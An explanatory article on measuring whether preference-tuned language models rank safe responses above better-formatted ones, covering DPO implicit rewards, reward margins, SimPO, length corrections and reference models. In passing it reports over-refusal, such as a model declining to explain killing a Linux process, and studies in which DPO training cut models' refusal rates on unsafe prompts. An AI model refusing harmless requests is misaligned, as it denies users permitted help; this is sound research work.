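# Measuring Whether Tuned Language Models Put Safety Above Style

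## What does it mean for a model to put safety above style?

Most chatbots built on large language models have gone through preference tuning, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward responses that people or other models judged to be better. Those judgements mix safety with style. An annotator may pick a response because it declines to help with a crime, or because it has clear headings and a comfortable length. The tuned model learns to favor both safe responses and well-presented ones, and these preferences conflict when the harmful response is the better-presented one. Researchers can estimate the strength of each preference from the probabilities the model assigns to different texts, if they can also run the version from before tuning. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Much of that evidence covers only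 how often a model ranks the better response first, not by how much.

### From pretraining to preference tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns probabilities to each possible next token based on those before it. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict tokens in huge collections of web pages, books and code. Nathan Lambert gives the usual range as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more in *Lecture 1* of a course on language-model training. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B adds George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

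Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. Tülu 3, a tuned version of the same Llama model, completes Lambert's sentence with the name, adds the dates of the two terms, and stops. The model at the end of supervised fine-tuning usually becomes the reference model, a fixed baseline that researchers compare with the model after preference tuning.

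Preference tuning needs a different kind of data, made up of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which the supervised model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Labellers often give a graded verdict, from "much better" down to "about the same". But according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, almost everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training, so the training data lose most of the information about how much better a response was.

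Developers can use the pairs to fit an explicit reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, instead raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. A model tuned with DPO defines an implicit reward, which is a scaled comparison of its probabilities with the reference model's. Preference tuning is rarely the last step. Many recipes follow it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Lambert lists agentic and multi-turn training as the additions of 2026.

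### Why one set of pairs teaches both

The label on a pair records which response the labeller preferred, but not why. An explicit reward model therefore compresses harmlessness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, as Lambert puts it. DPO has the same problem, because the model can lower its training loss by learning any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses, even one the labeller didn't care about.

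*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a preference set of 200,000 prompts used to train its reasoning model. Of these, 11,881 come from three safety collections and are mixed with chat, maths, coding and science prompts. For every prompt, the developers took the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model presumably declines harmful requests more reliably, but it also writes better, so training on these pairs rewards both. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this single stage raised the average safety score from 65.8 to 67.7 and the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 43.9 to 50.6.

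Which responses win in preference data depends a good deal on who did the labelling. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted the features that distinguish responses in seven feedback datasets and estimated how each one changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. In votes on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raise the win rate by 19 points, and refusing lowers it by 31. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points. Structured formatting wins fairly consistently across the datasets. Developers commonly mix these datasets, which may reinforce a style preference while training the model on contradictory signals about safety.

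Annotators' explanations also suggest that style influences their choices, though this evidence is weaker. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, 31.2% of the written justifications contain words about length or detail and 16.5% contain words about helpfulness. Keyword counts are crude, and "detailed" may be praise for substance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, annotators form a judgement from whichever dimension happens to be salient. Some data show hardly any bias toward style. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and neither length nor refusal distinguished them much.

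In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at what tuning extracts from preference pairs. They froze two of Google's Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on that could only turn interpretable internal features up or down. In the smaller model, disabling the add-on's use of style features raised the preference loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its use of features for ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. Disabling style features also raised the loss more in the larger model, but the gap was smaller. These results come from one general dataset, UltraFeedback, and a dataset with more safety pairs could well give different ones.

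### Telling safety from style

A safety distinction is a difference in whether two responses help with or cause harm. A style preference is a preference for one form of response over another with the same content. Four responses to the prompt "How do I get onto my neighbour's wifi without them knowing?" can illustrate both.

| | Plain | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | I can't help you get onto a network without the owner's consent. You could ask your neighbour for a guest password. | **Wifi access** • I can't help you get onto a network without the owner's consent. • You could ask your neighbour for a guest password. |
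| **Unsafe** | *(Two sentences with working steps for the break-in.)* | *(The same steps, as bullets under a bold heading.)* |

Comparing the two plain responses isolates the effect of safety, and comparing the two safe responses isolates the effect of style. If a model leans toward formatting, the plain safe response and the formatted unsafe one form a conflict pair, because the safer response has the style the model favours less. Comparing the formatted safe response with the plain unsafe one is nearly useless as a test, because the model could rank the safe response first for either its safety or its formatting.

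Training data can contain many such uninformative pairs. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) created this situation deliberately. It showed models a user's past choices in which a value always came with a surface trait, for instance avoiding harm with formal language, and then offered new choices with the traits swapped. Nine models followed the value in 30% of cases on average, less than chance. The models picked up the pattern from examples in the prompt, without tuning, so the figure does not carry over to preference tuning, although the ambiguity in the examples does.

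Real responses are less tidy than the table. If a curt refusal and a kind one give the same information, they differ only in tone, which belongs under style. But kind refusals usually contain more information. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection to a related topic, partial compliance (general information without usable detail) and full compliance. Its 480 participants had less than half as many negative perceptions of partial compliance as of direct refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) likewise found milder reactions to refusals that came with an explanation. Neither result measures a preference for style alone, because explanations and general information are content. That content may also make a response more helpful, and helpfulness is distinct from both safety and style. The labelling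 guide in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) scores helpfulness separately from safety, giving a bare refusal 0 out of 3 and a refusal with a useful next step 1.

Warnings are even harder to classify as safety or style. If someone asks whether bleach and vinegar make a good bathroom cleaner, a response might say that the mixture gives off toxic gas. That sentence sounds cautious, and it may also prevent serious injury. A workable test is whether deleting the warning would remove information that bears on harm. By that test, the gas warning is a matter of safety, while a closing reminder to "always be careful" is mostly tone.

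Tone can itself cause harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified how 16 models declined harmful requests. Among refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, around 40% presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. The study did not measure how users reacted, but clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude toward people in distress, so gentler wording is plausibly safer here. A fair comparison of safety with style should leave out pairs in which tone may affect safety, or report them separately.

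### Four things "priority" can mean

Saying that a model puts safety above style can mean any of four things. The first is that the model scores the safe response above the unsafe one when their style is the same. The second is that it does so by a large reward margin, which is the safe response's reward minus the unsafe one's. The third is that it still scores the safe response higher when the unsafe one has the favoured style. The fourth is that the ranking holds after further fine-tuning, meaning any training after preference tuning.

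A model can satisfy some of these and fail the rest. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, for three models given the wifi prompt.

| Model | Safety margin, same style | Style margin, both safe | Plain safe minus formatted unsafe | Safety margin after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 3.5 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

All three models rank the safe response first when style is equal. Model A does so by a narrow margin, but it still ranks the safe response first when safety and style conflict, because formatting changes its scores by less than that margin. Model B's safety margin is eight times as wide, yet it scores a nicely formatted break-in guide above a plain refusal. Model C does best on every measure at first, but after further training it ranks the unsafe response first.

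Width alone is therefore weak evidence that a model puts safety above style. The comparison depends on how strongly a model holds safety distinctions relative to style preferences on a common scale, and A scores higher than B on that measure. With the invented scores, the conflict margin is simply the safety margin minus the style margin. But formatting may well change a real model's score for a refusal by a different amount than its score for a set of instructions, so conflict pairs need to be tested directly.

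### Why a refusal rate is not enough

The most common safety figure for a chatbot is its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. Suppose each of the three invented models writes whichever of the four responses it scores highest. Before any further training, all three write the formatted refusal, so their refusal rates on this prompt are identical. The refusal rate doesn't reveal Model B's weakness, because a model that words its own answer can combine the safe content with the favoured style.

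Refusing is also not the same as being safe. *XSTest*, a widely used set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, tests for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks dangerous. Lambert's example is a model that will not explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts but would be useless. Its refusal of the Linux question would not put safety above style either, because neither answering nor refusing does any harm.

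A response can also fail to refuse and still give the user nothing dangerous. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used an automatic classifier that labels refusal and harm separately. Among responses to unsafe prompts that did not refuse, the classifier marked 62% as harmful when the model began unaided, 89% when the researchers started the response with the word "How", and 1% when they used another opening. Li and colleagues also found responses that state a refusal and then do the task, or state agreement and then don't do it, so they coded what each response delivered, regardless of any stated refusal or agreement.

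A refusal rate also doesn't measure changes in how models refuse. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%.

### What it is for a model to hold a preference

A tuned model has a preference if, under stated conditions, it gives one kind of response a higher probability than another. This preference is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A model can prefer safe responses without believing that theft is wrong, and its preference does not depend on what it writes about its reasons. In the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical justification 92% of the time and GPT-4o gave no substantive reason 92% of the time. Those figures describe how the refusals were worded and do not show which model would keep to the safe response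 under pressure.

A model's predictions about its own behaviour are another kind of evidence. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asks a model whether it would refuse a request, then sends the same request in a fresh conversation and records what happens. The first step collects a self-report and the second observes behaviour, and only the second bears directly on the disposition. Economists have long made a similar distinction for people: Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference. A language model's disposition can at least be calculated, since anyone with the weights can compute the probability of a given response, even one the model would almost never write.

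## How is a preference read from a model's probabilities?

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability. A log-probability of −40 corresponds to a probability of about four in a billion billion.

Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so long responses score low whatever their content, and a low score does not show that the model disfavours a response. The implicit reward addresses this problem by comparing the tuned model's probability for a response with the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from a standard account of how people choose between two things, and the derivation also shows which rewards researchers can compare.

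### From choices to scores

The account is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of one beating the other. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, with hidden rewards r(x,y₁) and r(x,y₂), the model is:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

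Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although real groups of labellers may well have them.

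To train an explicit reward model, developers look for the function r that makes the labellers' recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ is the rejected one.

### The best model for a given reward

Written out with its penalty, the goal of the reinforcement learning stage is to find the model π that maximises:

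average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the responses that π generates to them. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

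*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty, subtracting β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each response. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. An explicit reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns it into minimising the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]. The new denominator resembles a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function:

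Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

We now have to minimise the divergence between π and π_r, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions are identical. So π_r is the best possible model for the reward r. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

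Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5 each, rewards of 0.1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The multiplying factors are exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, and Z(x) is 1.86. The optimal model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

### Running the solution backwards

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the formula on which the whole measurement rests:

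r(x,y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Anyone who can run both models can compute it. Nobody can practically compute the second, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another to the same prompt:

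margin = β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

In the example with two responses, the implicit rewards are 0.038 and −0.062. These don't match the original rewards of 0.1 and 0, but the two implicit rewards still differ by 0.1.

Because of the missing term, raw rewards can't be compared across prompts. If a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but rewards of 5.1 and 5.0, the optimal probabilities are again 0.73 and 0.27 and the implicit rewards are again 0.038 and −0.062, even though the actual rewards are much higher. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, rewards that differ only by an amount fixed by the prompt lead to the same choices and the same optimal model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes this amount as an explicit offset, which cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's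 to get a margin. Comparing the margins of safety and style pairs fairly also requires a common scale.

DPO puts the margin into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the loss −log σ(margin). Each update gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the same log ratio without starting from reinforcement learning. They treat the ratio π/π_ref as representing the information that turns the reference model into the tuned one. If tuning made safe sentences more probable, for example, the ratio is higher for those sentences. They prove that when preference labels encode exactly this information, the log ratio is the only form of reward, up to a constant, that recovers the intended model. This condition is demanding because the models that supply the chosen and rejected responses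 must have a particular mathematical relation. Synthetic tests agreed with the proof, and real instruction-following data seemed to fit this reading better than the assumption that labels describe the intended model directly.

### A worked example

The log-probabilities below are invented, and β is set to 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The refusal and the harmful answer are responses to one prompt, and the formatted and plain answers are responses to a different, harmless one.

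| Response | Tuned model | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −40 | −55 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answer | −90 | −70 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Formatted answer | −200 | −212 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Plain answer | −205 | −207 | 2 | 0.2 |

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so each reward is 0.1 times that difference. The safety margin is 1.5 − (−2.0) = 3.5, so the implied preference is σ(3.5) ≈ 0.97. The style margin is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the implied preference is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73.

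An implied preference is the chance that a labeller whose tastes matched the implicit reward would pick the first response, not the chance that the model would write it. The tuned model's log-probabilities for the refusal and the harmful answer differ by 50, so the refusal is exp(50) times as probable as the harmful answer, a far larger ratio than 97 to 3.

These figures also depend on β. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5. With that value, the same log-probabilities would give margins of 17.5 and 5.0, and both implied preferences would rise above 0.99. The order of the responses and the 3.5-to-1 ratio between the margins would stay the same. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of a preference from a margin published without its β.

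A more serious limit is that the margin also depends on the reference model's preference. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) show this in *AMaPO* by writing the DPO margin as the tuned model's preference for the chosen response minus the reference model's. In the safety pair, the tuned model's log-probabilities favour the refusal by 50 and the reference model's favour it by 15. The difference of 35 gives the margin of 3.5. In the style pair, the tuned model favours the formatted answer by 5, while the reference model favoured the plain one by 5.

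So the margin measures what preference tuning added. If supervised fine-tuning had already produced a gap of 50 in favour of the refusal over the harmful answer, and preference tuning had left it unchanged, the safety margin would be zero even though the tuned model still overwhelmingly favoured the refusal. The margin can also be positive when the tuned model still favours the harmful answer. If the reference model favoured that answer by 60 and the tuned model by 25, the safety margin would be 3.5, exactly as in the table. Judging how strongly a tuned model favours the safe answer therefore requires its own gap as well as the margin.

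### Models tuned by other methods

The formula also applies to models that were not tuned by DPO. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any fine-tuned model is the optimal one for some reward. If the reward is β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the exponential in the closed-form solution turns it back into π/π_ref, the reference probabilities cancel, and the result is π itself. This works for both reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised training, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) covers the supervised case.

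This is an algebraic identity, so it holds even for a model trained on nonsense. But Mitchell and colleagues also have evidence that the log ratio captures useful behaviour. They computed it between a small tuned model and its untuned base, then added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. Across three model families, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between small and large tuned models, as judged by GPT-4. They could also shift a model's balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training by mixing log ratios in different proportions.

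For a model tuned some other way, the margin measures the total effect of the training that separates it from the reference model. The margin isn't enough to identify which reward the developers used, and the two models don't determine β. Mitchell and colleagues set β to 1 in their main formula.

Even a model tuned by DPO may be far from the optimum that the derivation assumes. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that at the optimum the implicit margin equals the margin of the explicit reward that produced the labels. They give an example in which an explicit reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while a language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the right one. This example doesn't show how accurate either kind of reward is in general.

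The training method also affects how wide margins get. A label always marks the same response as better, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin widens. *SLIME* (2026) summarises the theoretical result that, with such one-sided preferences, the implicit reward tends to infinity and the penalty for leaving the reference model stops working. Identity preference optimisation, which was designed to prevent this, pushes the log-ratio gap of every training pair toward the same target, so its margins on those pairs would reveal little about which of the model's preferences is stronger. Comparing the margins of two models trained by different methods is therefore risky, even when β is the same.

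### When the reference model is wrong or missing

Developers do not always release the reference model. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, could include DPO-tuned models only when their reference models were available. *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark, also needs both the tuned model and its reference, because it sums the difference between their log-probabilities over every token.

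Using the pretrained base model as the reference instead would make the safety margin include what supervised fine-tuning taught the model about this pair. If the base model gave the refusal a log-probability of −75 and the harmful answer −72, the margin in the worked example would rise from 3.5 to 5.3. The larger margin is reasonable for measuring the effect of all training since pretraining, but it overstates the effect of preference tuning. A reference model from an unrelated family would be worse, since its pretraining data would also affect the margin.

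Some researchers leave out the reference model when none is available. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, sets π_ref to 1, which reduces the reward to β times the tuned model's log-probability. In the worked example, this changes the safety margin to 5.0 and the style margin to 0.5. Safety then seems ten times as strong as style, up from 3.5 times, but part of that increase comes from refusals being short.

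*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests reward models on subtle errors and on style, scored DPO models trained on four preference datasets with and without the reference model. Their accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 62.1% with it and from 44.6% to 54.4% without it. Two of the four scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, when the reference model was omitted.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that the implicit reward did not need a reference model in one case of best-of-N sampling, where a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already ranked the answers well by itself, so subtracting its log-probabilities added little. This may not hold for safety and style, where the responses differ much more in length and wording, which affect the raw log-probabilities.

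### SimPO, a reward without a reference

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, designed a reward that never needs a reference model. SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, |y|:

SimPO reward = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

SimPO's reward is the response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. *ξ-DPO* (2026) explains that removing the reference model from DPO without also dividing by length leaves the chosen and rejected responses unbalanced. Huang and colleagues describe SimPO as a special case of the DPO reward, with length normalisation and a reference model that treats all tokens as equally likely. After division by length, such a reference adds the same constant to every response's reward, so it cancels when two responses are compared.

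Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to fix a mismatch in DPO. The DPO reward compares two models, but only one of them generates the responses. They looked at training pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset that the DPO reward ordered correctly. In almost half of these pairs, the tuned model gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO removes the mismatch by using this average as the reward, a property that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also highlights.

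SimPO's training loss adds a target margin γ, which requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by at least that amount. Raising γ steadily improved the share of held-out pairs the model ordered correctly, but its writing quality, measured by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, first improved and then declined.

Length normalisation matters a great deal for refusals, which are usually shorter than the harmful answers they are compared with. When Meng and colleagues trained a version of SimPO without it, the correlation between average log-probability and response length was 0.82, against 0.34 for standard SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. That version also scored chosen responses below rejected ones when the chosen response was shorter.

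SimPO rewards and DPO rewards measure different things, so they can give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose the refusal in the worked example has 20 tokens, the harmful answer 60, the formatted answer 200 and the plain one 164. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, and the table uses 2.0.

| Method | Safety margin | Style margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO reward with the reference, β = 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
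| Same reward with the reference left out | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| SimPO reward, β = 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The SimPO reward is higher for the harmful answer than for the refusal because the harmful answer's average token is more predictable (−1.5 against −2.0). The complete refusal is still far more probable than the complete harmful answer, so ordinary sampling would produce the refusal far more often. A SimPO margin is most informative for a model trained with SimPO. For any other model, it compares how predictable the two responses are per token, which is a useful check on length effects but a poor substitute for the DPO margin.

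### How the margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less probable

All of these methods train on a difference, which can grow in several ways, even when both answers become less probable. In the earlier example, the refusal and the harmful answer had reference log-probabilities of −55 and −70. If tuning lowers the refusal to −60 and the harmful answer to −110, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −4.0. The margin is again 3.5, but the refusal is about 150 times less probable than before tuning.

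Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to the weights that both responses share. Let g₁ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, and let g₂ be the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO update, the changes in log-probability are roughly proportional to these expressions:

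chosen: ‖g₁‖² − g₁·g₂

rejected: g₁·g₂ − ‖g₂‖²

The overlap g₁·g₂ is large when the same weight changes make both responses more likely, which tends to happen when the responses share many tokens. Subtracting the second line from the first gives ‖g₁ − g₂‖², which is never negative, so the gap between the responses widens or stays the same. The change in each response's probability depends on the overlap, as these invented values illustrate.

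| ‖g₁‖² (chosen) | ‖g₂‖² (rejected) | Overlap | Chosen changes by | Rejected changes by | Gap changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the bottom row, the rejected response becomes more probable. If that response gives instructions for a crime, training has made the model more likely to write it, even though the margin improved. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on pairs of summaries, the two log-probabilities mostly rose together in Mistral 7B and fell together in Llama-3 8B.

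When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked which responses gained in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the chosen response's probability. In their simplest test, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but most of the gain went to harmless variants such as "yes". Training it to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

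The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two responses to every prompt with each model, and trained each model by DPO to prefer refusals, which was the only aim of the training. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a separate ranking model to pick which one to mark as chosen. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new prompts. This happened even though the training loss went down throughout.

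Pairs of two refusals resemble the pairs that isolate style, since neither response is harmful. But picking the chosen refusal at random had much the same effect, so we can't conclude that a preference for better-worded refusals displaced safety. The similarity of the two responses seems to matter more. Razin and colleagues measured similarity with a score based on the model's internal representations of each response, and training on higher-scoring pairs lowered the chosen responses' probabilities more. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen response's probability, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less.

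Won and colleagues explain displacement differently, arguing that broad goals such as following instructions well spread probability over many acceptable responses, so the response marked as chosen loses some of its share. They find that this spreading helps general instruction-following. A fall in one refusal's probability is therefore not a problem if the probability moves to other refusals, but researchers cannot tell whether it does from a margin computed on two fixed texts. To find out, they need each response's log-probability before and after tuning, and a fresh sample of the tuned model's responses.

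## How can safety and style margins be compared fairly?

The worked example gave a safety margin of 3.5 and a style margin of 1.0. Both come from the same formula with the same β, but their ratio is also affected by differences between the two pairs of texts in length, wording and how much changes from one response to the other. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the model holds safety three and a half times as firmly as formatting. Researchers can correct for some of these differences afterwards, though doing so has drawbacks, or choose texts that need less correction.

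### Why raw margins mislead

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose tuning raised the average log-probability per token by 0.1 in each of two answers. With β = 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens has a reward of 1.0 and an answer of 150 tokens has a reward of 1.5. The margin of 0.5 comes entirely from the difference in length. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives this length effect as the reason for using the mean over tokens in DPO training instead of the sum.

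Length is more likely to bias margins on test pairs sampled from the tuned model than on held-out pairs from the original preference dataset. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the DPO reward correlates only weakly with length on preference data like the training set, but substantially on responses sampled from the tuned model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the implicit reward to pick winning and losing responses for a new preference dataset, and the winners were 1,031 characters longer on average.

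Refusals are also short and formulaic. Many open with the same few words, and tuning can make those words far more probable, so a wide safety margin may mostly reflect the increased probability of one stock sentence. In the worked example, the refusal gained 15 units of log-probability over 20 tokens, while the formatted answer gained 12 over 200.

The safety and style comparisons also differ in how much text changes. Replacing a refusal with instructions for a break-in changes nearly every token. Adding a heading and bullets to an answer leaves most of its words in place, and those shared words contribute similar amounts to both rewards, so they mostly cancel in the margin. A difference between the safety and style margins may therefore partly reflect how much text changed.

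### What each correction costs

The most common correction is the one in *Limite 1B*, which averages the log ratio over a response's tokens:

mean reward = (β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Unlike SimPO's reward, this keeps the reference model. The table shows the results for the worked example, using the earlier token counts (20 for the refusal, 60 for the harmful answer, 200 for the formatted answer and 164 for the plain one).

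| Reward | Safety margin | Style margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, β = 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean over tokens, β = 5 (as in *Limite 1B*) | 5.4 | 0.24 | 23 |

Averaging over tokens makes safety look 23 times as strong as style, because the refusal's gain is divided by so few tokens. Averaging favours responses in which tuning concentrated its effect on a few words, while summing favours long responses.

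Results from training are also mixed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to a variant of DPO clearly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and suggests that this is because the model then maximises reward per token at the expense of total reward. When Meng and colleagues added length normalisation to DPO, one benchmark score rose from 15.1 to 21.0 in a setting where the training data had a strong length bias, but fell from 26.8 to 21.7 in another setting. This evidence is only suggestive, because a method that works badly for training may still work well for measurement. Both the sum and the mean are easy to report, and if safety beats style on only one of them, the result probably depends on length.

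Researchers can also subtract a penalty proportional to length. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, this reduced the average length difference from 1,031 to −21. But researchers have to choose the size of the penalty, and choosing one that removes the effect of length assumes that a good response is no more likely to be long than short. *Reward Bias Substitution* raises the same objection to a related correction, and warns that removing one bias during training can push a model toward another.

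Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards corrects for the arbitrary scale of each model's scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for every reward model and dataset, which suits a comparison between models. Doing it separately for safety pairs and style pairs would be a mistake. If safety margins average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and style margins average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, both become 1.0 and the fourfold difference disappears. The divisor should be the standard deviation of the rewards for all responses pooled, after subtracting each prompt's average reward to remove its unknown offset. A shared divisor leaves the ratio of safety to style unchanged, so it helps only when comparing one model with another. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024)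 describes similar objections in reinforcement learning, where dividing by length gives too little weight to tokens in long responses and dividing by the standard deviation distorts how much easy and hard questions count.

If the responses are matched in length, the margins can be compared without dividing by anything. But lengthening a refusal to 60 tokens means adding an explanation or an alternative suggestion, which changes its content, and the model may rarely write refusals that long. Length is also part of some styles. In *RMGAP*, response length varied with how concise and how structured the responses were meant to be. A reasonable compromise is to match the lengths of the safe and unsafe responses within each style and let the formatted versions of both be longer by the same amount. Length then affects the style margin but not the safety margin.

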